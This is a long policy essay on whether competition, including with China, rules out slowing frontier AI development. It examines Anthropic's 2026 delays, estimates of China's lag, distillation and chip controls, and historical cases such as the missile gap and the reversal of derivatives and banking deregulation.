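In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record against Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Amodei pointed to choices that had lost the company money or time, such as holding back Mythos. Calvin listed nine failures. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which covers the exchange, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic for bold stands taken "at substantial cost" but finds some of its other actions deeply disappointing. He adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that circumstances sometimes force the company to act as it does, for better or worse, in ways that are not obvious.

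Lists of examples are unlikely to settle whether Anthropic is a good company, because each side can keep adding to them, but they are a better test of the competition claim. Every choice Amodei can prove set the company back is evidence that it had room to choose. If it could give up much of a several-month lead over Mythos, it can't explain its failures just by pointing to its rivals. It has to explain why each precaution it didn't keep would have set it back more than the ones it did.

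Some failures have little to do with falling behind. A bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted it was better than nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. Rivalry among American developers can't explain why the draft would override state law, since a state's safety law applies to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. A company might still prefer a single national rule because it is simpler to follow.

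After the leak, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise the draft. Amodei went further in his November essay, writing that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter in most areas. Whatever the reasons for its earlier position, Anthropic was able to drop it after a few weeks of criticism, and none of its rivals had to change course first.

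Amodei also thinks visible caution can help a company compete. He writes that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but worries that some candidates name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic.

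If Amodei is right, a careful company may gain researchers, not lose them as people usually argue. That would make his delays smaller sacrifices than they look, but it would also make competition a weaker reason for taking shortcuts.

### How much the delays prove

In all these cases the company stayed in business and near the front of the field. That refutes the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. But people who say competition forces safety shortcuts mostly mean something narrower, that it prevents delays long enough to matter.

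Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Dario's essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowing down. By that standard the delays were short. A company may be able to afford a delay of six weeks but not one of six years. The cost per week would probably also rise as the delay grew, because a company that is slightly late loses some sales, while one that is a generation behind may lose most of its customers.

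None of the delays in 2026 stopped a company's whole business. OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling models, and some research continued. Tech Trenches observes that Anthropic delivered everything it was selling that quarter on schedule. The companies seem to have picked the precautions that cost them least, which is sensible, but outsiders can learn little from that about whether they would take expensive ones.

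Both companies were rich, and Anthropic's leaders are unusually well protected from impatient investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the board. The company is legally required to weigh its public mission against shareholders' financial interests. A smaller developer with impatient backers might be unable to slow down.

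But wealth doesn't remove all the pressure. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. That is about six years of revenue at the third-quarter pace, so the company needs to keep growing quickly. If it later argues that it can't afford a long pause, a large part of the reason will be contracts it chose to sign.

The same prospectus shows how difficult a longer delay might be. Mowshowitz infers from it that Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would not pace its development alone. The six-week delay and the 14-day rule are small exceptions to that conclusion.

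Tech Trenches suspects the delay is partly for show. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. The blogger does believe the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders may soon be able to check the delay, since the embedded evaluators could look up both dates, ask the engineers why the first one changed, and publish what they find.

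On balance, the delays are strong evidence against the excuse that a leading company could not spare a few weeks for a test, but they provide much less evidence about whether one could stop for a year.

### A delay that would settle more

A more decisive case would be a company that was level with its rivals, had little money to spare, and had not just had an accident. It would announce a delay of about a year and stop selling something customers wanted. Outsiders could check the dates, and everyone would know that its rivals were carrying on. If the company were still close to the frontier two years later, it would be hard to argue that competition rules out long delays. If it had lost most of its customers and researchers, that would support the competition claim much better than any theoretical model can.

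No company is likely to volunteer for a delay so that researchers can measure its effects. This reference suggests studying accidental delays instead, such as when a data centre opens late or a long training run fails. Companies don't choose these delays for being harmless or well timed. Researchers could compare what happened to revenue, hiring and model rankings after unplanned delays of two weeks, two months and six months. They would need internal dates that companies normally keep secret, though embedded evaluators may be able to see them.

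They would also need a good measure of how far each company had fallen behind. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict the next piece of text. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently, so they would have to agree on a method before anyone could use it to compare them.

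Anthropic will face a smaller test in January 2027, when it has to decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough to start pretraining. An extension would be better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks, especially if OpenAI or Google had just released a better model. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will need to know what standard it set for itself and whether the evaluators agree that it met that standard.

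## Would China overtake if the United States slowed down?

When Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down in 2026, each had most reason to fear the other. A law that slowed every American developer at once would remove that fear and leave only foreign rivals, which in practice means China.

Reuters reported that Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", a loss he thinks would endanger every American family. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* David Sacks warns that every month counts. Dario Amodei, who wants to slow down, makes a narrower claim. Qian quotes him as writing that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes".

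All four men assume that China is pursuing the same goal, is close behind, and would keep its pace if the United States slowed down. These are separate claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### What China is trying to build

American officials describe AI development as a race with a finish line. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note.

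China's national plans focus mostly on spreading AI through the economy. That doesn't make China's aims harmless. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that the country's military and security agencies have long wanted AI too. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that talk of a single race obscures the differences between two sets of goals.

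*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China accepts models a year or two behind the American ones while it learns to make better chips, and tries to win by using AI in robots, drones and industry. Alexander infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because the delay would alarm them if they did.

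Chinese companies sound much more like American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company is trying to build AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of superintelligence as the goal. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June 2026 that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year.

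Both China and the United States have companies racing to AGI. People who say that China isn't racing usually compare the Chinese government with American companies. The Chinese government does not seem to have decided to fully back its companies in that race. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but a government can change its policy in less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

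### How far behind China is

Most estimates put China between three months and a year behind the United States in AI. The newsletter ChinaTalk builds its estimate on the work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that favours more caution about AI, bases its estimate on dozens of tests. The security company Recorded Future (2025) made an earlier estimate. Sacks has given two figures, one of them reported by Zuhair in *Chinese AI Models Trail U.S. by Just 3 to 6 Months*. Amodei gave his estimate in a November essay, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to him.

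| Who | Chinese lag | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | 3 to 6 months | Generative AI models |
| Sacks, as AI czar | 3 to 6 months | Chinese models in general |
| Sacks, after leaving | 6 to 9 months | The American lead in general |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | How long ago American models had the same test scores |
| Epoch AI | About 7 months | Average lag between public releases |
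| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | Epoch's figure plus 2 months for unreleased American models |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | American frontier developers against Chinese models |

The largest disagreement is about models that nobody outside a company can test. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so release dates make the gap look smaller than it is. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Tang as saying that the gap "may in fact be widening" because of unreleased American models. He has a company to fund and may want more support from Beijing, so he may have a reason to exaggerate, but admitting to being further behind is unlikely to attract customers.

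A small difference in test scores can reflect a lag of many months. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That is consistent with a lag of seven months. If the best score rises by half a point a month, a model 2.7 points behind is more than five months behind. On a test where the best models score close to the maximum, even a long lag leaves only a small difference in scores.

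A lag of six to nine months has the most support. China is therefore close behind, and this part of the argument holds.

### Following and leading

Chinese developers may be close behind American developers because they can follow them. ChinaTalk's analysis, published in December 2026, calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to avoid the wind. The best-known form is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese labs also buy training data for much less once it is a few months old, and use methods that American labs have already shown to work.

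The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese labs. According to ChinaTalk's account of its reasoning, the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. ChinaTalk therefore puts the lag at 6 to 7 months now, and at 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow American work. It warns that evidence on distillation is scarce, and suspects that other ways of following American work narrow the gap a little more.

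The effect of an American slowdown depends on how it is done. A government could limit what goes into new models, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, which is four doublings, adds 13 months to the American lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. On that estimate, if China's computing power stayed the same, American labs would lose a little over three months of their lead by giving up half of theirs, and about six and a half months by giving up three-quarters.

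| American advantage in computing power | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting always wins back 6.5 months | Lead if drafting always closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 0 months | 3.3 months |

The last column is probably more realistic for small leads, because a follower that gets closer has less to copy. In either case, American labs could lose half their computing power and stay ahead. This agrees with ChinaTalk's own conclusion that limits on inputs would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

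The calculation rests on assumptions that could be wrong. One is that every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. Another is that no Chinese lab will find a much more efficient way to train models and keep it secret. ChinaTalk considers such a discovery unlikely, since labs with more computing power can run more experiments and should find more of these efficiency gains. Automated research is a bigger worry. If AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, and only American labs have to keep it out of their research, a lead measured in months could disappear much faster than the table suggests.

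The same numbers offer little support for a long pause. If American labs stopped improving their models, Chinese labs would catch up in 6 or 7 months by copying existing models, or in about 13 months without copying. They might then get stuck. In *America First*, mtslive argues that labs that depend on frontier models for their progress won't necessarily take the lead when those models stop improving. But Chinese labs have capable researchers and their own chips, so it would be rash to count on them staying stuck for several years.

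A partial slowdown could last longer. If American labs worked at three-quarters of their present speed and China kept its pace, the American lead would shrink by three months a year, so a lead of 6.5 months would last a little over two years. That is about the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, but well short of the many years that Eli Lifland thinks are necessary.

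### Holding finished models back

The other slowdown ChinaTalk considers is a release delay, in which labs keep building but test their models for longer before selling them. For example, an American lab might finish a model in January. If the lab releases it at once, Chinese labs match it seven months later, in August. If the lab waits until July, Chinese labs can't study the model until then and may not match it until the following February.

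The true gap between the countries would then have grown from 7 months to 13, although the American public would have waited six months longer for the model. In the worst case for the United States, Chinese labs don't need the model and match it in August anyway, so the true gap stays at 7 months. ChinaTalk expects a release delay to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it.

In that least favourable case, however, newspapers would report that a Chinese company had matched the best American model only one month after its release. A release delay can therefore make China seem to be catching up when nothing has changed, and a government that bases its decisions on public releases would probably end the delay too early.

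Delaying a model's release removes only some of the danger, because the lab can still use the finished model to build the next one. For that reason, ChinaTalk doesn't call a release delay pacing. The delay does give time to test whether the model would help someone attack a power grid before it goes on sale. American labs would lose sales in the meantime, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of those customers would go to Chinese companies.

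### What has happened since November

Chinese developers have recently begun to lose some of their American inputs, so there is now some evidence of how they manage without them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. American labs had already become better at blocking distillation. Anthropic claims, according to ChinaTalk, that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them.

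Z.ai missed the November date for its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One insider partly blamed the new defences against distillation. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

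The two restrictions take effect at different speeds. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan says that blocking distillation mostly hurts the later stages of training, which delays updates to existing models. Cutting off rented computing power hurts pretraining, which a new flagship model needs. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can support long training runs.

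Some Chinese companies can withstand American chip controls for longer than others. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have stockpiled Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't profitable and need to keep releasing new models to raise money. One analyst says that for companies like these, stalling is "an existential risk".

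This is the best evidence so far that China can't simply keep up its pace without the United States. The evidence is early, and most of it comes from unnamed people talking about plans. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the quality of its latest model. The evidence also comes from a period when the United States withheld its technology but kept developing AI itself. If American labs slowed down but kept renting out chips and selling access to their models, Chinese labs might not slow down.

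Amodei wants to slow American labs while cutting China off. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his November essay, says he thinks tighter export controls would give American companies room to be more careful. That makes sense, because the controls lengthen the American lead, which a slowdown would shorten. They would also benefit Anthropic by holding back some of its cheapest competitors.

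The New Indian Express finds a tension in asking the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. It cites a model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it loses its chips. If the model is right, evidence about accidents would do more to persuade China to slow down than any export rule, and Amodei's plan to seek agreements with Beijing matters more than his plan to restrict it.

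Beijing will need some persuading to slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes, says American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running." A Chinese official who believed this would see no point in slowing down, for the reason Johnson gives.

China's government may still slow its developers for reasons of its own. *China's Mythos Moment* points out that Mythos's hacking abilities led the White House to set up what amounts to a pre-release approval system, and asks whether Beijing will panic in the same way when a Chinese lab builds something similar. Beijing has already made chatbots respect "core socialist values", so it is unlikely to ignore a model that can break into its own ministries.

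### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could comfortably slow down. None of them had a clear answer. Judging by the policies they supported, she writes, the answer seemed to be "the larger, the better."

Qian thinks people still worry about China overtaking because they keep adding other Chinese strengths to the comparison. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power is useless for AI without advanced chips. Some well-known researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and both countries' labs train largely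 on the same Western pages, which weakens the claim that China has more data. In her view, none of these would let China overtake during a slowdown, but each makes Americans feel that their lead isn't safe.

Sacks's two estimates support her. As AI czar, he said that China was 3 to 6 months behind and warned against too much regulation. After leaving, he said 6 to 9 months and drew the same conclusion. If he thinks either lead rules out stricter regulation, his position has little to do with the size of the lead.

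The best reply to Qian is that nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. Estimates differ by months, a thief who copied a model's weights could erase the lead in a day, and overestimating it might let an authoritarian government take the lead. A careful government would therefore want to keep some of its lead in reserve.

That is a good reason to keep a reserve, but the government can decide how large it should be, just as a pilot can say how much extra fuel is enough. The US government could, for example, always keep four months of its lead in reserve. With a nine-month lead, it could spend five months on testing and security, but would have to end that work sooner if a new estimate of the lead came in lower. People who can't name any lead that would be large enough are arguing against slowing down at all, and should defend that position directly.

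Amodei comes closer than most to naming a figure for how much the United States could slow down, since he sets the limit at the size of its lead. According to Mowshowitz, he also says that this lead is already large enough for the country to take reasonable precautions. But Qian also quotes him as wanting the lead to be "as large as possible", and a country that took this literally would never slow down, because doing so would shrink its lead.

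### What chip sales say about the hurry

If every month counts, the United States should want to recover the months China gains from American technology at least as much as it wants to save months on safety tests. Until late 2026, it mostly didn't act that way.

In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits. They could also legally rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. All of this also left fewer chips for American developers. Amazon says it can't meet its customers' demand for computing power this year or next, so American companies would have used most of the chips that went to China.

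Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth. Without these sources, China would have about 55% of its present supply. At a little over three months per doubling, the loss would set China back by nearly three months, twice as long as the delay Anthropic chose for its next model. This is a rough figure that depends on the assumptions behind it, and middlemen would find new routes. But it suggests that a government worried about single months could have gained more time by cutting off these sources than by leaving out a safety test.

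China depends on this supply because it can't yet replace it. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

Sacks answers that the sales keep China dependent on American chips. Beijing seems to agree, and has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make its companies buy Chinese chips. This reduced the harm that the American approval could do, but China was also refusing the dependence that was supposed to justify the sales.

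The people making this argument also have financial interests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" and proposes selling it more Nvidia chips in response. Sacks pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales while he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies, according to a New York Times investigation described by 80,000 Hours. He says ethics officials approved his position.

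American policy has since become more consistent. The November rule closed part of the rental market, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure from both parties in Congress for stricter controls in the annual defence bill. Some of that pressure came from a spying scandal rather than a new estimate of the gap.

The earlier sales show that Washington accepted losing some months of its lead for money or diplomatic gains, so it can't refuse to give up any for safety just because months are precious. The sales don't prove that China would stay behind if American labs slowed down, since a government can be careless about a real danger.

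### A rival that had stopped racing

The United States has believed before that a dangerous rival was ahead of it or close behind. Three of those contests ended long enough ago to compare the belief with the facts.

In 1939, physicists who had fled Europe warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was sensible because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months before. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany's effort shrank to small-scale work on a reactor. The Manhattan Project grew enormously over the next two years, partly to beat Germany to a bomb, though Germany was no longer trying to build one.

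In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left when he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, but almost nobody followed him. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later recalled that its staff never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered.

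The scientists could not have known in 1942 what the German army had decided, and in 1945 there was still a war with Japan, so it would be unfair to call the German threat a pretext. But the case shows that a project begun to beat a rival can easily continue after the rivalry ends, because by then it has staff, money and other uses. Anyone who justifies an AI programme by citing competition with China should therefore say in advance what they would do if China turned out not to be racing. It is also easier to find out whether China is racing than it was to learn Germany's plans in 1942, because Chinese companies publish much of their work.

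### A gap that was not there

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets might have as many as 500 long-range missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

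The Kennedy administration kept building anyway and settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Better information had corrected the estimate without changing the policy, and Qian expects much the same from better measurements of the AI gap.

The missile gap doesn't show that fears about Chinese AI are exaggerated. Estimates can be wrong in either direction, and the Soviet Union later overtook the United States in long-range missiles, around 1970, perhaps partly in response to the American build-up. Analysts also had much less evidence in 1957. Today anyone can download a Chinese model and test it, so a mistake that large is unlikely for released models, though still possible for those that companies keep private.

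### A rival that carried on

The contest over biological weapons best supports Johnson and Sacks, because the Soviet programme grew after Richard Nixon gave up the American one in 1969. In the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat to work on them under cover of civilian research. It came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

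American restraint didn't slow the Soviet programme, partly because people inside the programme didn't believe the restraint was real. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were secretly continuing too. He changed his mind when he visited the old American sites in December 1991 and found nothing there. The treaty had no inspection system, so neither side had been able to check on the other for two decades.

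So a rival may well keep going after the United States stops, even if it has signed a promise not to. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on China following an American example. The objection is stronger for AI, because the United States would have no fallback comparable to Nixon's nuclear weapons.

But the United States can slow Chinese developers down as well as itself, because they still train many of their best models on American chips and learn from American models. Nothing the Americans withheld would have stopped the Soviet programme, which could grow microbes in its own fermenters. The American advantage over China will shrink as Huawei's chips improve, which is a reason to use the lead for safety work in the next few years rather than later.

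## Reforms defended by competition and later reversed

Nobody can fully check whether China would overtake the United States until the United States has slowed down. Older claims about competition can be compared with what happened later. In several industries, governments loosened a rule partly because they feared losing business to rivals, then tightened it again some years later. These reversals are not enough to prove that the fears were false.

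### What a reversal proves

Restoring a rule shows that it is possible now, but whether it was possible earlier depends on what changed in between. Suppose a country drops a safety rule in 2000 because it expects to lose a third of an industry to its neighbours, then restores the rule in 2010. If the neighbours have since adopted the same rule, the country may have been right both times. If they haven't, and the industry stays anyway, the country could probably have kept the rule all along.

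These reversals often follow a disaster. A disaster makes people expect more harm from loose rules, but it doesn't weaken foreign rivals. A government that restores a rule for this reason could have kept it all along, but didn't think the added safety was worth being less competitive. A disaster that hits several countries at once is harder to interpret, because the rivals may tighten their rules too.

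If the industry leaves after the rule returns, the people who predicted that it would leave were right, whatever one thinks of the policy.

A legislature can restore a reporting rule in a few weeks, but some of the harm done while the rule was gone can't be undone. Nobody can bring back people who died in a crash or recall an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The policy Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, which is to win the race first and write the rules later, therefore depends on being able to regulate in time.

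### American derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In a typical swap, one party pays the other a fixed interest rate and receives a rate that moves with the market. Banks mostly arranged swaps directly with their clients, or "over the counter", rather than on an exchange. At the end of 1998, the sums used to calculate payments on over-the-counter derivatives totaled an estimated $80 trillion, far more than the money at risk.

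The legal status of swaps in the United States was unclear, because futures contracts generally had to trade on an approved exchange to be legal and a court might decide that a swap was a future. In May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures, asked for comments on whether it should regulate over-the-counter derivatives. In September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. In October Congress limited the CFTC's power to regulate swaps until the following March, as the Treasury and two other regulators had asked. Two committee chairmen also asked regulators for a study. One of them told a U.S. Senate hearing that their request followed the fund's near-collapse and the CFTC's hints that it might regulate swaps on its own.

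The regulators replied in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). They warned that legal uncertainty could damage American leadership "by driving transactions off-shore", and unanimously recommended excluding most swaps between large, experienced parties from the futures law. Industry groups had also portrayed themselves as vulnerable to foreign competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. Congress broadly followed the regulators' recommendation when it passed that Act in December 2000.

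The competition argument supported only part of what Congress did. Traders had reason to go abroad if an American court might cancel their contracts. Congress removed that danger by declaring swaps legal. It could have done so and still let a regulator supervise them, but it left most of them unsupervised. It also exempted much of the trade in energy, although the President's Working Group on Financial Markets had wanted to keep commodities with finite supplies out of the exclusion. Energy companies such as Enron benefited from the exemption, which Congress largely ended in 2008.

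The working group had acknowledged that regulation might become necessary later, and its members promised to keep monitoring the market. But once the Act was law, the CFTC could do little about what it saw unless Congress passed new legislation.

The market then grew greatly, especially in credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay. *The Turner Review* (2009), an account of the financial crisis by the British regulator Adair Turner, puts the gross value of these contracts at over $60 trillion by the end of 2007. The American insurer AIG had sold many of them. In September 2008 a credit rating downgrade required it to hand over collateral it didn't have, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. The official American inquiry into the crisis later called the 2000 Act a key turning point, though its Republican members dissented. Derivatives were only one of several causes,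 and the CFTC had already exempted most swaps in 1993, so the Act mainly stopped regulators from changing course. The government eventually recovered its money from AIG with a profit, but many people who lost their homes in the recession never got them back.

AIG ran much of this business from London, but the losses still reached the United States. So when Congress reversed course in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, it applied the new rules to foreign swaps with a direct and significant connection to American commerce. The act required standard swaps to go through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and collect collateral from both. It also required many of these swaps to trade on open platforms, and dealers to register and report their trades.

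Competitive conditions had changed by the time Dodd-Frank passed. In September 2009, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, had agreed that standard derivatives should go through clearing houses, so the United States could expect its main rivals to adopt similar rules. Dodd-Frank alone therefore doesn't prove that the United States could have regulated swaps by itself in 1999.

But the United States began requiring clearing in 2013 and trading on platforms in 2014, well before the European Union did in 2016 and 2018. During those years, American traders worked under stricter rules than their main rivals, so the period is a fairly good test of the old prediction.

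Evangelos Benos, Richard Payne and Michalis Vasios, in *Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (2020), found that dealers moved much of the euro swap trading they did with each other from the United States to Europe. They also found that the contracts most affected by the platform rule became cheaper to trade, because dealers had to compete harder for customers. Surveys by the Bank for International Settlements show that the American share of the world's trade in interest rate derivatives rose from about 23% in April 2013 to about 41% in April 2016. Most of that rise came from heavier trading in dollar contracts, so the rules probably didn't cause it. But the prediction that the United States would lose its leading position under stricter rules was clearly wrong.

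### British bank supervision

When Parliament set the powers of the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in 2000, it told the regulator to consider Britain's competitive position as a financial centre. Ministers wanted supervision that banks would find attractive. *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation* reports that Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator had faced political pressure for a light touch and that adopting it was a mistake. A comment piece in The Independent noted that Gordon Brown had reaffirmed his support for light-touch regulation in a speech less than two years earlier, but added that this was political and economic orthodoxy at the time.

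*The Turner Review* called the phrase "light touch" something of a caricature of the FSA's approach. The FSA had plenty of rules and enforced them. But it assumed that markets would mostly correct themselves and that a bank's managers understood its risks better than any official could. Its supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had the right procedures and seldom asked whether its business was too risky. When a bank proposed someone for a senior risk job, the FSA looked for signs of past dishonesty and largely let the bank judge whether the person was competent.

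Northern Rock suffered a run on its deposits in September 2007, and a year later the government had to rescue much larger banks. It put £45.5 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland alone and didn't sell its last shares until May 2025, at a loss of about £10 billion. Parliament had replaced the FSA years earlier.

It is harder to say how much of this damage came from light supervision. Turner compared several countries and found no clear link between the style of supervision and success. In the United States, a bank of Citibank's size had more than 30 examiners from one agency on site. The FSA planned to assign 10 to 20 people to a major bank even after its reforms, none of them permanently on site. Yet the American system had done no better at preventing failures. Canada supervised its banks much as Britain did and came through the crisis relatively well. Turner put more of the blame on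 weak capital rules and regulators' failure everywhere to look at the financial system as a whole.

Turner did blame the concern with competitiveness, though. In June 2009 the Financial Times reported that the FSA would put less emphasis on competitiveness, in a passage that the Financial Transparency Coalition reproduced in *Confessions of the London regulator* (2009). Turner said that regulators in many countries had cared too much about making their home markets attractive to the industry.

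The FSA hired 280 extra staff and began to question banks' business models. The law journal article *The Trajectory of Regulatory Reform in the UK* describes how the crisis exposed the weaknesses of the old approach and how the government elected in 2010 announced new institutions. In 2013 Parliament divided the FSA's work between two regulators, one of them part of the Bank of England, and gave neither the FSA's old instruction about Britain's competitive position. From 2019 the largest banks also had to separate ordinary deposits from investment banking.

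Britain made some of this reversal alone, but as with derivatives, part of it was possible only because other countries acted too. Turner thought that rules on bankers' pay needed international agreement, because the FSA couldn't control what foreign banks paid in London and, by acting alone, might put British banks at a disadvantage abroad. Stricter international rules on bank capital followed in 2010.

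Banks warned that they might leave. HSBC began reviewing the location of its headquarters in April 2015, the government announced a cut in its tax on banks' balance sheets that July, and in February 2016 HSBC decided to stay. The tax cut may have persuaded HSBC to stay, or HSBC might have stayed without it. London's share of the world's foreign exchange trading rose from about 37% in 2010 to about 43% in 2019, so stricter supervision evidently didn't drive this business away.

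Parliament brought competitiveness back in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which gives both regulators a secondary objective of helping the British economy compete internationally and grow, as far as this is compatible with their main duties. In the same year the regulators removed a cap on bankers' bonuses that Britain had inherited from the EU.

The 2023 change doesn't prove that the rules of the 2010s were unsustainable under competition, just as Dodd-Frank doesn't prove that regulation was sustainable in 1999. Competition had become harder by 2023, because Britain had left the European Union and London's banks had lost their automatic right to serve customers there. Parliament also made the new objective secondary, which suggests that it remembered what had happened the last time.

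### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that an aircraft meets the safety rules. Manufacturers had long argued that faster approvals would help American industry compete with foreign companies, and on 5 October 2018 President Trump signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more of this work. On 29 October, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia.

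*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing built the MAX in response to competition from Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that fitting new engines to the 737 made little sense and that the right answer was probably a new aircraft. Then the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, called to say that he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, which was first certified in 1967. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

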